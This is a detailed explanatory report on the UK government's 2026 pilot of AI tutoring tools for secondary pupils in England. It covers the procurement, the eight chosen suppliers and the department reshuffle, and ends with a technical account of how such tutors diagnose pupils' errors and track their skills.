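# The pilot of AI tutoring tools in England's schools

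## Why the government wants AI tutors in schools

The AI Tutoring Tools Pioneers Programme is a UK government pilot of software that tutors secondary school pupils in England. Each tool uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help pupils with schoolwork and adapt to their answers. Ministers announced the plan in January 2026 and said that schools would have the tools by the end of 2027. Their reasons were that poorer pupils do much worse than others in the exams pupils sit at 16, and that richer families are more likely to pay for private tutors.

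### Schools, departments and year groups

The programme covers only England; Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own school systems. The UK government press release that launched the plan, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, does not mention England, but Whittaker's *Ministers to trial AI tutoring in England's schools* does. In England, the Department for Education (DfE) sets policy and distributes money. Local councils and academy trusts, which are charities that the DfE funds directly, run the state schools and mostly choose their own software.

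The DfE's partner in the pilot was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), created in 2023. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called it "a department that made sense", but Andy Burnham's new government abolished it in July 2026. Responsibility for AI strategy and AI adoption in the public sector passed to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The fact sheet leaves out the Incubator for AI (i.AI), the government's in-house team of AI engineers, which runs the programme with the DfE. Lucy Powell also replaced Bridget Phillipson, who had announced the tutoring plan, as education secretary that July, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026).

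In English schools, pupils are 13 to 14 in Year 9, 14 to 15 in Year 10 and 15 to 16 in Year 11. At the end of Year 11 they sit GCSEs, national exams in individual subjects, graded from 9 (the highest) to 1. According to Schools Week, a trade newspaper, grade 4 is a "standard" pass and grade 5 is a "strong" pass, which is the one used to judge schools in league tables.

Free school meals are the usual marker of poverty in English school statistics, because eligibility depends on a low family income. The Education Policy Institute, a research body, points out that parents are more likely to find work as their children grow up, so fewer pupils count as disadvantaged at the end of secondary school than at the end of primary. *Key stage 4 performance* sets out the broad definition that the Department for Education uses for its exam statistics, which counts pupils as disadvantaged if they qualified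 for free school meals at any point in the past six years, have spent at least a day in local authority care, or left care through adoption. This definition covered 28.2% of pupils finishing Year 11 in 2024-25. In the launch announcement, ministers used a narrower group for their headline figure, the 450,000 children "on free school meals" in Years 9 to 11.

### The attainment gap

Ministers described the problem using one measure, the share of pupils who get grade 5 or above in both English and maths. Chantler-Hicks reports in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that 25.6% of disadvantaged pupils reached that standard in 2024-25, compared with 52.8% of other pupils. The DfE puts the gap at 27.3 percentage points, the same as a year earlier and up from 25.2 points in 2018-19, the last year of exams before the pandemic.

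Changes in grading can move a pass rate even if pupils know no more than before, so the DfE also publishes a gap index. It ranks all pupils in state-funded schools by their average grades in English and maths, then measures how much lower disadvantaged pupils typically rank, with zero meaning no difference. The index fell from 4.07 in 2011 to 3.66 in 2017, then rose to 3.94 by 2023. In 2025 it was 3.92, so well over half of the earlier narrowing had been lost.

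The Education Policy Institute put the gap at 19.1 months of learning in 2024, a month more than before the pandemic, and attributes the whole increase to higher absence among disadvantaged pupils. If this is right, better help with schoolwork may do little about the cause of the recent widening, at least where pupils get the help in school. But most of the gap predates the pandemic, with 25.2 of the 27.3 points already there in 2018-19.

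The measures sometimes differ on small changes. Between 2024 and 2025 the DfE's index fell slightly, while the Education Policy Institute (2026) found that the GCSE gap had widened again to 5% above its 2019 level. Kenney (2026), in *9 things we learned from 2026 key stage 4 data*, reported that the 2026 results showed the largest fall in the gap since before the pandemic, although it was still wider than it had been then (Tes, *Disadvantage gap at GCSE narrows but still above pre-pandemic level*, 2026).

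Experts warned that nobody could tell whether the improvement was real. While the government moved families onto Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, it let pupils keep their free school meals even if their family's income later rose above the limit. As a result, the disadvantaged group grew from 26.5% of the year group in 2023-24 to 28.2% a year later, and it now includes some pupils whose families are no longer poor. These pupils could raise the group's average without any pupil learning more. This will also make it hard to tell whether AI tutors are responsible if the national gap narrows later.

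### Who pays for private tutoring

Phillipson called tutoring "a privilege of the lucky few". The most recent survey evidence only partly supports this. *Private Tutoring 2026* (2026), from the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, reports a survey by the polling company Ipsos of 3,214 pupils aged 11 to 17 in England and Wales in the first half of 2025. It found that 29% had had a private tutor at some time, up from 18% in 2005. Pupils from the best-off households were more likely to have had one (30%), but 23% of those from the worst-off households had too.

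Place and ethnicity make a bigger difference to whether pupils have had private tutoring than how well-off their household is. In London 45% of pupils had, compared with 27% in the rest of England. The figure was 64% among Black pupils, 50% among Asian pupils and 20% among White pupils. In deprived areas, only 10% of White pupils had ever had a tutor.

The survey probably understates the income gap in tutoring. Ipsos asked whether a pupil had ever had tutoring, so one hour before a mock exam counts the same as three years of weekly lessons. It also left out independent schools, which many children from the richest families attend.

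Schools also arrange one-to-one or small-group tuition, which 22% of the worst-off pupils had, compared with 19% of the best-off. Separate polling of teachers in 2025 found that 58% of schools had cut their tutoring since the year before. The National Education Union's *Sutton Trust on private tutoring* blames the cuts on ministers' decision to scrap the National Tutoring Programme, a subsidy for tutoring in schools, in 2024.

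The available price figures are rates advertised by companies that sell tutoring, and families may pay different amounts. *How much does tutoring cost in the UK in 2026?* (Cohantimur, 2026) took medians from 38,602 listings on the marketplace FindTutors. An hour of GCSE maths cost £20 in person and £25 online, and an hour of English cost £23.50 in person and £25 online. TheTutorLink's *How much does tutoring cost in the UK?* (2026) draws on four platforms and gives higher prices of £25 to £32 online for GCSE subjects and £32 to £42 in person in London. At these rates, one hour a week in one subject over a 39-week school year costs between £780 and about £1,640. Tutoring in both English and maths costs roughly double.

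### From marking tools to tutors

The DfE started with AI for marking and moved from there to AI tutoring. *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises an article in which Ben Williamson, an education technology researcher, traces three years of English policy. According to Williamson, the government began with proof-of-concept prototypes, went on to pilots, and expects to finish with one standard model of AI tutoring for schools nationwide. He objects that this plan leaves no room for the view that AI is a contested technology whose place in schools deserves wider democratic debate.

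The first substantial funding came in January 2025. The UK government's *AI teacher tools set to break down barriers to opportunity* (2025) reports that 16 developers, including start-ups and universities, shared £1 million, an average of £62,500 each. They had until April to build prototypes that would help teachers with marking and feedback, while teachers kept oversight of the feedback. Each tool was designed for a particular age group and subject. One might read handwritten English essays, another might comment on the maps and diagrams that pupils draw in geography, and another might identify common errors in a class's maths work so that the teacher could plan the next day's lesson. Developers estimated that some of the tools could save up to half the time teachers spend on formative assessment, which means checking pupils' progress during a course.

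DSIT put £3 million into a library of curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil work, now called the AI Content Store, for developers to use in training their tools. The government reported that a language model's feedback was accurate 67% of the time without such material and 92% of the time with it, and concluded that teachers could rely on the tools. It did not explain what counted as accurate. If the 92% figure is right, about one piece of feedback in twelve is still wrong. A teacher looking over the comments on a pile of essays is much more likely to catch the error than a pupil who is working alone and needed help in the first place.

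A second phase followed in October 2025, again with up to £1 million. The Department for Education's award notice of 26 September, *Project_9906 AI Tools for Education Phase 2* (2025), lists six suppliers: King's College London and five small companies. Their contracts total about £995,000, including VAT. The department's notice of 13 October, under the same title, gives details of only five contracts, worth about £842,000. It omits King's College London without explanation, although the accompanying text still refers to six awards.

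The suppliers had until 30 June 2026 to test their prototypes in real working conditions. The DfE was buying only research and development, and the competition excluded adopting any tool in schools or purchasing any finished product. These tools, too, were for teachers, to help them assess progress and give feedback.

Summatic, one of the 16 developers of January 2025, was already planning a tool for pupils. Its platform for maths students aged 16 to 19 would find their weak areas and generate unlimited new questions for them to practise on. An AI tutoring tool goes further, because the model's output reaches the pupil in the middle of a task, usually before any teacher has seen it. Teachers therefore have to oversee it in some other way. The DfE announced the tutoring tools before the marking contracts had finished, with five months of the second phase still to run.

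### The announcement of January 2026

On 26 January 2026 the government said that teachers and companies would start designing tools together in the summer term. Trials in secondary schools would begin later in the year, and the tools would be available to schools by the end of 2027. Companies would compete for the work through a tender, and the government aimed to bring their products "to a similar level of quality". Ministers also promised benchmarks, fixed sets of tests for comparing AI models, so that parents and teachers could trust the tools pupils used. School staff would get practical training. The tools would follow the National Curriculum, so that they built on what pupils were learning in class.

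Ministers cited evidence that one-to-one tutoring speeds up learning by around five months, a figure that comes from studies of human tutors. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the tools would provide "extra help for kids who couldn't otherwise afford it".

The week before it announced the plan, the government had launched a consultation on children's use of social media and on banning phones in schools. It had also put £23 million into expanding the EdTech Testbed, a separate scheme for more than 1,000 schools and colleges to try out education technology. Its safety standards for AI products in education had been updated too, to address risks to pupils' learning and their emotional and social development. Phillipson said it was "non-negotiable" that the tutoring tools be safe and support learning.

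The government assured teachers that the tools would complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it, and Phillipson spoke of "the human connection that only great teachers can provide". It made no such promise to human tutors, and Chantler-Hicks noted that it was unclear how involved teachers or tutors would be when pupils used the tools. Cat Scutt, deputy chief executive of the Chartered College of Teaching, the profession's membership body, thought designing the tools with teachers would "significantly increase the chance of success", though she called the task "incredibly complex".

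The government promised to make tools available to schools, a looser commitment than the headline number of pupils suggests. It did not say whether schools would have to pay for them, or how disadvantaged pupils in particular would come to use them. Ministers said evidence from the trials would inform the tools' wider use, but they had set the date for that wider use before any trial had begun.

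## The tender, the contracts and the companies chosen

### How a DfE plan became a DSIT programme

In January ministers said that a tender for the tutoring tools was running, but companies had nothing to bid for until April. The DfE took the first formal step on 13 February, when it published a preliminary market engagement notice, which public bodies use to consult suppliers before deciding what to buy. The notice, *AI Tutoring Tools for Education* (2026), valued the work at £1.5 million before VAT. The DfE expected the work to run from 15 June 2026 to 14 May 2028, with the option of another year, and thought it would particularly suit smaller companies, charities and social enterprises. It planned to publish the tender on 11 March.

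Officials met interested suppliers online on 18 February. They asked what makes a safe tutoring tool hard to build, especially one for disadvantaged pupils, and how government and industry could work together on safety, evidence, connections to schools' data systems and national expansion. After the meeting, the DfE invited every supplier to fill in a form that would help it "shape the commercial strategy". The link to the form was broken, and the DfE replaced it the next day, leaving suppliers six days to answer.

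DSIT, the buyer, published the tender on 17 April, five weeks later than planned. Its notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, cites the DfE's February notice as DSIT's own early market engagement, so the DfE's meeting with suppliers served as preparation for DSIT's contracts. Between the two notices, the total value rose by 60%, to £2.4 million before VAT, and the time available fell from 23 months to about nine. The contracts end on 31 March 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Medly AI raises $8m*.

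DSIT's programme most likely replaced the contract that the DfE had planned. The DfE's intended start date was a day before DSIT named its winners, and i.AI's web page about the programme, *AI Classroom Tutors*, lists the January announcement, the call for bids and the choice of companies as stages of one effort. DSIT may have become the buyer because i.AI was part of it. But neither department's notices explain the switch, and the DfE could still want a longer contract for supplying the tools to schools. DSIT's contracts do not cover that, and the DfE's planned dates ran into 2028, after schools are supposed to have the tools.

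### Who could bid

The government invited bids on 16 April in the press release *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, offering £300,000 each to up to eight organisations for tools in English, maths, science and modern foreign languages. The January plan had covered Years 9 to 11, but the April plan dropped Year 11, the GCSE year. Ministers kept their figure of 450,000 disadvantaged pupils, although two year groups would contain only about 300,000 if the three are similar in size.

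According to the press release, the tender was already live, but DSIT published it a day later on Find a Tender, the government's website for public contracts. DSIT posted three versions within eight minutes and a fourth on 29 April. Stotles, a company that tracks public contracts, holds an early copy, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, which shows a closing date of 1 May. The last version moved this to noon on 5 May, the date in the press release. Even then, companies had only 18 days to express an interest.

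DSIT ran the competition by invitation, and officials approached some companies directly. Any other supplier that believed it met the entry conditions could ask to take part.

The conditions favoured established companies. A bidder, alone or in a consortium, needed "exceptional expertise" in one of two fields. It could be an education technology company operating at significant scale in English secondary schools, with access to strong AI developers, or an AI company with products in use at scale and a partner that knew English schools. DSIT asked for proof of scale in only one field, so a small specialist could still join a larger partner.

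Each bidder also needed a working product that secondary-age pupils had already used, in a school or with a tutor. The product could be a full tutor, but DSIT would also accept a chatbot that answered questions about the curriculum, a generator of practice questions, a tool that commented on pupils' work or a system for tracking their progress.

Requiring earlier use by pupils keeps out products assembled for the competition. This deals with part of a problem that Libby Hills, a former headteacher who founded Ed Technical, described to Kenney in *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners*. Hills saw a "huge distinction" between companies that put their own brand on a lightly adapted ChatGPT and companies that had spent a long time on teaching methods and safety. The requirement does not show that a product teaches well, since a lightly adapted chatbot can also have plenty of users.

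Each bidder had to bring three or four state-funded partner schools in England, with at least 500 pupils in Years 9 and 10 between them. In at least three of the schools, the share of pupils eligible for free school meals had to be above the national average of 25.7%, and no more than one school could select pupils by ability. DSIT also set minimum inspection grades and ruled out schools with unresolved safeguarding problems. If no two companies share a school, eight pioneers would bring at least 24 schools and 4,000 pupils.

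Newcomers had to persuade several headteachers within weeks, at schools with less money and time to spare than most, while companies that already sold software to such schools could probably find partners easily. The inspection rules excluded the schools in most difficulty, although DSIT said that from September 2026 it might add schools in more deprived areas or with weaker technology.

### What the research exemption allows

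Public bodies normally have to follow the Procurement Act 2023 when they buy something above a certain value. The Act governs how they advertise contracts, compare bids and report the results. It exempts some research and development contracts. DSIT relied on this exemption on the grounds that its contracts were meant to produce results that benefit the public and did not include providing any AI tutoring tools.

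In its February notice, the DfE had described its plan as information technology services worth more than the threshold at which the Act's rules apply. DSIT treated the work as research, which let it invite the companies it wanted, design its own competition and move faster. It named the winners two months after publishing the tender.

DSIT still borrowed some of the Act's methods. It called its process a "competitive flexible procedure", the Act's term for a competition whose stages the buyer designs. In the first stage, companies answered a questionnaire on whether they met the entry conditions and had the technical ability. In the two remaining stages, DSIT judged the bids against its award criteria. Stanciuc reports that 53 suppliers bid for the eight places.

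That freedom made the process less open. DSIT warned that its notices would leave out some of the information that procurement regulations require. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge why these eight bids were chosen over the other 45, or how much weight the assessors gave to helping disadvantaged pupils, which the government said every bidder had to address.

DSIT recorded the awards under the title *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the same title as the April tender but with a different reference number. It opened the new record with a second tender notice on 6 May, the day after the deadline for expressing interest. The procurement is therefore spread across three records on Find a Tender, including the DfE's.

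### What the government gets for £300,000

All eight contracts have the same terms. Each is worth £300,000 before VAT (£360,000 with VAT), bringing the programme total to £2.4 million (£2.88 million with VAT). Each contract pays about £33,000 a month before VAT over nine months, which would pay for a small team to adapt an existing product. This roughly matches DSIT's statement that suppliers would be "rapidly iterating on existing products".

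The sum is trivial for the larger winners. Medly AI, a start-up and one of the eight pioneers, raised $8 million from investors in August, weeks after its selection. Even a start-up may value the contract less for the money than for the chance to work with officials on what schools should expect from a tutoring tool, and to tell future customers and investors that the government chose it.

In return, DSIT wanted a standard, meaning a full account of what a high-quality AI tutoring tool should do, and a start on developing tools that meet it. It justified the spending by arguing that no existing product met its complete specification. It said that AI tutoring tools were few and limited in scope, had little evidence behind them, and mostly could not provide "full tutoring capacity".

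In the tender, DSIT expected tools to work with a digital version of the National Curriculum that was "to be published". According to *AI Classroom Tutors*, as archived in early July, the DfE was still building it. The digital version is meant to let software read the curriculum directly and match a pupil's practice to what the class is studying. Until the DfE finishes it, the pioneers have to make that match some other way, and may have to redo the work later.

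i.AI's page divides the pioneers' work over the coming year into three parts. The companies will revise their products with their partner schools and look for ways to fit them into lessons and work outside class. They will test new functions, including ways to pass on information about pupils' progress while protecting their privacy. They will also share what they learn with the government and the rest of the industry. i.AI listed the project as being in "discovery", the stage at which government digital teams normally investigate a problem before committing to build a service.

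The contracts do not pay for general use of the tools in schools. DSIT said it would buy tools for that purpose through "other sourcing procedures", separate from the programme. The DfE had made the same distinction in 2025 for its second round of marking tools.

A pioneer therefore has no guarantee that the government will ever buy its tool. Susan Acland-Hood, the DfE's most senior civil servant, told MPs on the education committee that "if it does not work, we will not do it" (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*).

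The research contracts end on 31 March 2027, and ministers want tools in schools by the end of that year. That leaves officials only nine months to study the results, decide what to buy, hold a competition and sign contracts. The research competition took four months from the supplier meeting to the awards, even with an exemption that a contract to supply tools could not use.

The government could save time by leaving schools and academy trusts to buy the tools themselves, or by starting the next competition before the pilot ends. The first option would make schools' budgets matter more. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* reports that pupils will get the tools free, but their schools might still have to pay. The second option would require the government to write a specification before the evidence was complete.

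### Who owns the results

DSIT and i.AI own the standard and the information that participants, including schools, share with the companies during the programme. The government intends to make both available to other developers through the Reading Room, an area of the AI Content Store, so that they do not have to pay to repeat the research.

Each company keeps the "foreground" intellectual property in its prototype, meaning what it creates during the contract. For example, if a pioneer finds that pupils in its partner schools skip long explanations, other developers should be able to read about the finding in the Reading Room, but they will not get the software the pioneer wrote in response.

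The split gives companies a reason to take part, since few would hand over their product for £300,000. It also means public money will improve products that schools may later have to pay for. How much the public gets back depends on the quality of what goes into the Reading Room. Companies have an interest in describing their most useful discoveries as part of their prototypes, and DSIT's notices do not explain how officials would settle a dispute over this.

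The pioneers will also help write the standard that they and their competitors may later have to meet. There is a good case for involving them, because they know the practical difficulties better than officials do. But they could favour requirements that their own products already meet. Sharing the standard early would reduce this advantage, because competitors could object to a requirement or start working to meet it.

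Others doubt that a national standard is the right thing to buy. Katie Sharp, director of education at the Great Schools Trust, told Kenney in April that the most effective AI tools were those developed for particular teachers, pupils and curricula. She would prefer the government to help schools and trusts develop and share their own. Downes, in his commentary on Ben Williamson's critique of the policy, questions whether AI will develop predictably enough for the planned progression from prototype to pilot to national use. DSIT could address Sharp's concern with a standard that specifies what tools must achieve but allows different designs. To address Downes's, it would have to keep revising the standard after the contracts end, which the notices do not provide for.

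### The eight companies

DSIT published the awards on 16 June, and Kenney named all eight winners two days later. They range from one of the world's largest technology companies to recent start-ups.

| Company | Main business | In the government's June publicity? |
|---|---|---|
| Eedi | Maths questions designed to reveal pupils' misconceptions | Yes |
| ElevenLabs | AI-generated speech | Yes |
| Flint | A platform on which teachers set up AI tutoring activities | No |
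| Google | Gemini AI models and classroom software | No |
| Learn Anything | Educational software | Yes |
| Medly AI | Exam practice with AI marking and feedback | Yes |
| Pearson, with Anthropic | Textbooks and exams, including GCSEs; Anthropic makes the Claude AI models | Yes |
| Zero Gravity | Online mentoring for state school students applying to universities and jobs | Yes |

Medly AI was already selling software close to what the government wants. The software marks practice answers and explains in conversation where a pupil lost marks. Stanciuc reports that it combines seven language models and can read handwriting. Two former NHS doctors, Paul Jung and Kavi Samra, founded the company after growing up in families that could not afford private tutors.

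ElevenLabs, known for synthetic voices, and Zero Gravity, known for connecting students with human mentors, come from fields less closely related to tutoring. ElevenLabs presumably qualified as an AI company with access to expertise in English schools. Speech could be useful in language lessons or for pupils who struggle to read, but no company has yet published a detailed description of the tool it will build under its contract. Pearson's partnership with Anthropic matches DSIT's preferred combination more closely, since Pearson already works with schools across England and Anthropic supplies the AI.

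When the government publicised its choices in late June, it named only six companies. Computer Weekly described them as UK-based, and Kendall, then technology secretary, stressed that they were "based here at home". The publicity left out Google and Flint, which are both American. The government did not explain the omission, but the most likely reason is nationality, because Kendall was presenting the awards as support for British industry.

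A dispute with Google might explain why the publicity omitted that company, but it would not explain the omission of Flint, which remained a supplier. The British label was also imprecise, since Pearson's partner Anthropic is American too. Based on the publicity, the programme appeared to be worth £1.8 million, a quarter less than its actual value before VAT.

### Google's departure

By early July, Google was no longer a supplier. DSIT's record lists a notice ending a procurement at 10.37am on 2 July, a revised award notice nine minutes later and a notice with the contract details the next day. The change attracted little attention until the week of 20 July, when *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026) reported that PA Consulting had replaced Google. The other seven suppliers were the same as in June.

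The government declined to discuss the negotiations in detail but indicated that it and Google had failed to agree terms. "It would not be right to offer one supplier different, more preferable terms," it told Kenney. It said that when it cannot agree terms with a company, it moves on to the next suitable supplier. Google did not respond to repeated questions about why it had left, or to the government's account.

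That account fits the programme's design, because DSIT had said from the start that the contracts would be identical. A concession to Google would have meant offering the same to the other seven or abandoning that rule. The government did not say which terms were in dispute. Google might have objected to the ownership of shared information, the rules on pupil data or something more routine, such as liability, but no public evidence shows which.

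PA Consulting advises businesses and governments and develops technology for them, but it is not known for selling a tutoring product to schools. Every bidder had to have a product already in use with pupils, so PA Consulting probably bid with a partner that had one. The company did not answer Kenney's questions, and her report does not name any partner.

Before it left, Google was the only large developer of general-purpose AI models with a contract in its own name. Anthropic is still involved through Pearson. Google's exit may affect the finished tools less than the company's size suggests, because smaller companies commonly build on large developers' models, and a pioneer could still use a Google model. But officials lost the chance to work directly with Google, whose classroom software many English schools already use.

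### Who runs the programme now

On 20 July, less than three weeks after DSIT published the contract details, Downing Street confirmed that the department would close, Times Higher Education reported. A ministerial statement the next day presented the change as a way to spread work on science and technology across government.

It also split responsibilities relevant to the tutoring programme between departments. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) cites Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, who noted that the culture department would oversee i.AI. The Government Digital Service, which modernises online public services, also moved to that department. The business department took on AI adoption and preparedness, while the Cabinet Office became responsible for AI adoption within the public sector, according to the government's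 fact sheet.

In late July Kenney found it still unclear who would manage the eight contracts. She did not know whether the DfE would take over the whole programme or whether the new business and science department would have a role. She was also unsure how far Kanishka Narayan, the new minister for AI, would be involved. The Cabinet Office did not clarify this when she asked for comment.

On 27 July, DSIT's *Provision of Teacher Services* (2026), a notice about a related contract for teachers to work on the education benchmarks, still listed the department as the buyer. In mid-August, Stanciuc was still describing the tutoring programme as run by DSIT, with the DfE as its delivery partner. Contracts like these normally pass to whichever department inherits the work, so DSIT's closure did not in itself cancel them.

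As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced which department now holds the contracts. According to the best available account, i.AI belongs to the culture department and still works with the DfE. The DfE is the more stable partner. It hosts the AI Content Store, is building the digital curriculum and runs the EdTech Testbed, so it could probably keep much of the programme going whichever department holds the contracts.

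The reorganisation may still have delayed the pilot. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he did not expect to get anything done before September or October. Companies and schools could carry on without Whitehall for a while, but officials have to write the standard and someone with the authority has to approve it. A two-month delay would take up more than a fifth of a contract lasting about nine months.

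The Reading Room also seems to have fallen behind schedule. DSIT said in its award notice that access instructions would appear on the AI Content Store "next week". i.AI's page, as archived on 2 July, had the word "LINK" where the address should have been and a promise of further updates that summer. By early December there was no public sign that the Reading Room had opened.

Developers outside the programme have few other ways to get this help from the government. They can explore the material in the AI Content Store, which is open to the public as a test version. But the DfE's *Advanced Support Programme*, which offers the store's users technical advice and individual sessions with its engineers, excludes projects involving AI tutors or chatbots for pupils. If the Reading Room opens only when the research contracts end in March 2027, other companies will have at most nine months to study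 the standard and adapt their products before the government's deadline for getting tools into schools.

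## How an AI tutor works with a pupil and a teacher

The UK government has published little about how the eight tools will work and has mostly set requirements. It says the tools must follow the National Curriculum, help pupils when they get stuck, find topics that need more practice and show teachers how pupils are getting on. Companies could meet those requirements in very different ways. In June, Kenney found little detail on what the tools would look like, though Acland-Hood had told MPs that the DfE expected pupils to use them for things like homework, not in rows at screens during lessons.

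Eedi, one of the pioneers, has described its maths tutor in detail. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which Eedi wrote with Google's LearnLM team, explains how they connected a Google model to Eedi's website for a trial with pupils in Years 9 and 10, and includes the instructions they gave the model. That tutor was narrower than what the government wants. It covered only maths, started from multiple-choice questions, and had a human tutor check every message before the pupil saw it. Eedi may also build something different for the pilot, but any AI tutoring tool has to go through much the same steps, and Eedi's papers show most of them.

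### Working out what went wrong

The printed instructions include an imaginary Year 9 pupil called Rose, who has to find the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2. The answer is 16. Squaring −2 gives 4, and doubling that gives 8. 4 × −2 is −8, and subtracting −8 is the same as adding 8. In the instructions Rose picks −34, but suppose she answers 0 instead.

At least two mistakes lead to 0. Rose may have correctly worked out the first term as 8 and then subtracted 8 instead of −8. Or she may have squared −2 and got −4, which makes the first term −8, and then correctly subtracted −8 to get 0. An explanation of squares will not help if her mistake was in the subtraction, and a tutor that has only her final answer cannot determine which explanation she needs.

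Eedi tackles this with more than 60,000 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. Its writers match every wrong option to a common misconception. A question asking for the value of 3t² − 5t when t = −1 would separate Rose's two possible mistakes. The right answer is 8, a pupil who mishandles the subtraction gets −2, and a pupil who mishandles the square gets 2. The option a pupil picks points to the likely cause, though pupils also guess and misread.

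Eedi's *Launched* explains that the conversation begins only when a pupil gets one of these questions wrong. It stays on that topic until the pupil goes back to the lesson. In the 2025 trial, pupils could also ask for a tutor themselves, or leave at any point and get a pre-written hint.

Tools that accept typed working, handwriting or speech get more information than a click provides. Rose's working would show exactly where the sign went wrong, as long as the software read it correctly. The answer to this problem depends on the minus signs, so if handwriting recognition misses one, the tutor will correct a mistake that Rose never made.

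### Finding material to teach from

A general chatbot answers from what its model learned in training. A tutoring tool can also search a library of approved material and send the relevant parts to the model with the pupil's message, a technique called retrieval. Eedi hardly needs to search, because it stores the material with each question. For Rose, the platform sends the model the question, her answer, an explanation of the misconception behind that answer and the correct working. If a pupil just types "I don't get the homework on negatives", the system has much less information and has to search for suitable material.

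The AI Content Store exists partly for this purpose. The DfE has split its documents into passages of about 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), or somewhat under 400 words. Developers can search the passages by keyword, and the DfE has also prepared them for searching by meaning, according to its technical guide, *AIECS Public Serving API* (2026). To search by meaning, software converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "two minuses make a plus" can then find a passage on multiplying negative numbers that uses none of those words. Developers can also filter the results, for example to leave out material for primary schools.

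According to the government's *AI in education*, the DfE tested a prototype with teachers and companies in June 2025 and released the first version of the current service in February 2026. The government had earlier found that such material made AI feedback much more accurate, which suggests that retrieving it can help a good deal.

The service is not built to support live lessons, however. It accepts up to 100 requests a minute from each developer's access key, so two classes of 30 would exceed the limit if each pupil sent two messages a minute and each message needed a search. A company with many schools would have to keep its own copy of the material, which the service allows, and update it whenever the DfE makes a change.

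The library's lack of exam board material matters more. The DfE's *Licensing* (2026) lists the library's sources as the DfE, Ofsted (the schools inspectorate), the Standards and Testing Agency (which produces national tests for primary schools), the Education Endowment Foundation (a research charity) and Oak National Academy (a public body that makes lesson materials). Developers can reuse nearly all of this material free of charge if they acknowledge the source. In an earlier brief on Contracts Finder, a government website for public contracts, the DfE had warned developers that it had no specific agreements with exam boards. Year 10 pupils are studying for GCSEs that exam boards design, so a tutor without past papers and mark schemes lacks what these pupils most need to practise. Pearson, which sets GCSEs, has its own, but other pioneers would have to license such material or write substitutes.

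Oak's material is probably the most useful part of the library for a tutor. Developers can also download lesson transcripts, quiz questions and data on common misconceptions directly from Oak through Oak National Academy's *Oak Curriculum API*. Another Oak service lets an AI model look things up during a conversation. Oak National Academy lists 39 tools for this service, including one that gives the model an overview of the curriculum and others that search for and fetch lessons.

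Even with good material, a search can return a passage that is on the right topic but at the wrong level, or one that uses a different method from the teacher's. Schools teach several ways of multiplying out brackets, for instance, and a pupil who has half learned one may be worse off after a correct explanation of another.

### Estimating what the pupil knows

Eedi's platform also estimates the pupil's ability by predicting their score on the current quiz, and it uses the prediction to instruct the model. For pupils likely to score below 50%, it instructs the model to use brief, simple language. A single score for the whole quiz may not reflect a specific gap in a pupil's knowledge. Rose's predicted score is 86%, so the platform instructs the model to help her with more advanced concepts, although she has just made a mistake with a basic rule about negative numbers.

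The model had no record of earlier conversations either. One of the human tutors noticed that it could not greet a pupil as someone who had already come for help twice. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) registers a second trial to compare two versions of the company's tutor. One has only the current question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception, while the other also has the pupil's past results, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum.

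Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, is one way for software to keep a separate estimate for each skill. The pioneers may use other methods. The software starts with a probability, P, that the pupil has a skill such as subtracting negative numbers. It needs three other numbers: the chance that a pupil who has the skill slips and answers wrongly, the chance that a pupil without it guesses correctly, and the chance that a pupil without it learns it while working on the question.

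After a right answer, the software revises its estimate like this:

P(has skill, given a right answer) = P × (1 − slip) ÷ [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

After a wrong answer, it uses this instead:

P(has skill, given a wrong answer) = P × slip ÷ [P × slip + (1 − P) × (1 − guess)]

In both cases it then allows for learning:

new P = revised P + (1 − revised P) × learn

Suppose the estimated chance that Rose knows a skill starts at 0.40, with a slip chance of 0.10, a guess chance of 0.20 and a learning chance of 0.15. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75, and the allowance for learning raises it further to about 0.79. A wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08, which the allowance for learning raises to about 0.22. Two right answers in a row raise the estimate to about 0.95, a common threshold for moving a pupil on to something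 else.

The result depends heavily on the guess number. After a wrong answer, Eedi shows the pupil the same question again, and a pupil who rules out the first choice has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. If the guess number is one in three instead of 0.20, Rose's right answer takes her to about 0.70 instead of 0.79. If the tutor has just told her the answer, her right answer is no evidence of her skill, because a pupil who understands nothing is about as likely to enter it correctly as one who understands everything. Software that treats it as an ordinary right answer will record progress she may not have made.

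The standard version of the method also assumes that pupils never forget what they have learned, so a high score from October could stay high in May even if the pupil has forgotten the material.

### Choosing between a question, a hint and an explanation

Developers can write fixed rules for how much help the tool gives, such as a hint after one mistake and an explanation after three, or they can leave the choice to the model. Google and Eedi mostly left it to the model, but required it to ask one question at a time, keep messages short, address the specific misconception, let pupils leave if they wanted to and never give the answer.

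A poor reply to Rose would be: "Not quite! (−2)² is 4, so the first term is 8. Subtracting −8 means adding 8, so the answer is 16." Every statement in it is true, but Rose can enter 16 and carry on without finding out which step she got wrong or revealing it to the tutor.

A good reply might be: "You've put −2 in for r, which is the right way to start. What do you get for r² on its own?" If Rose says 4, she has squared correctly and the tutor can ask about 8 − (−8). If she says −4, the tutor can give a hint, perhaps by asking her to write the square as a multiplication. If she is still stuck, she needs an explanation, and the tutor could work through a similar problem with different numbers before she returns to her own.

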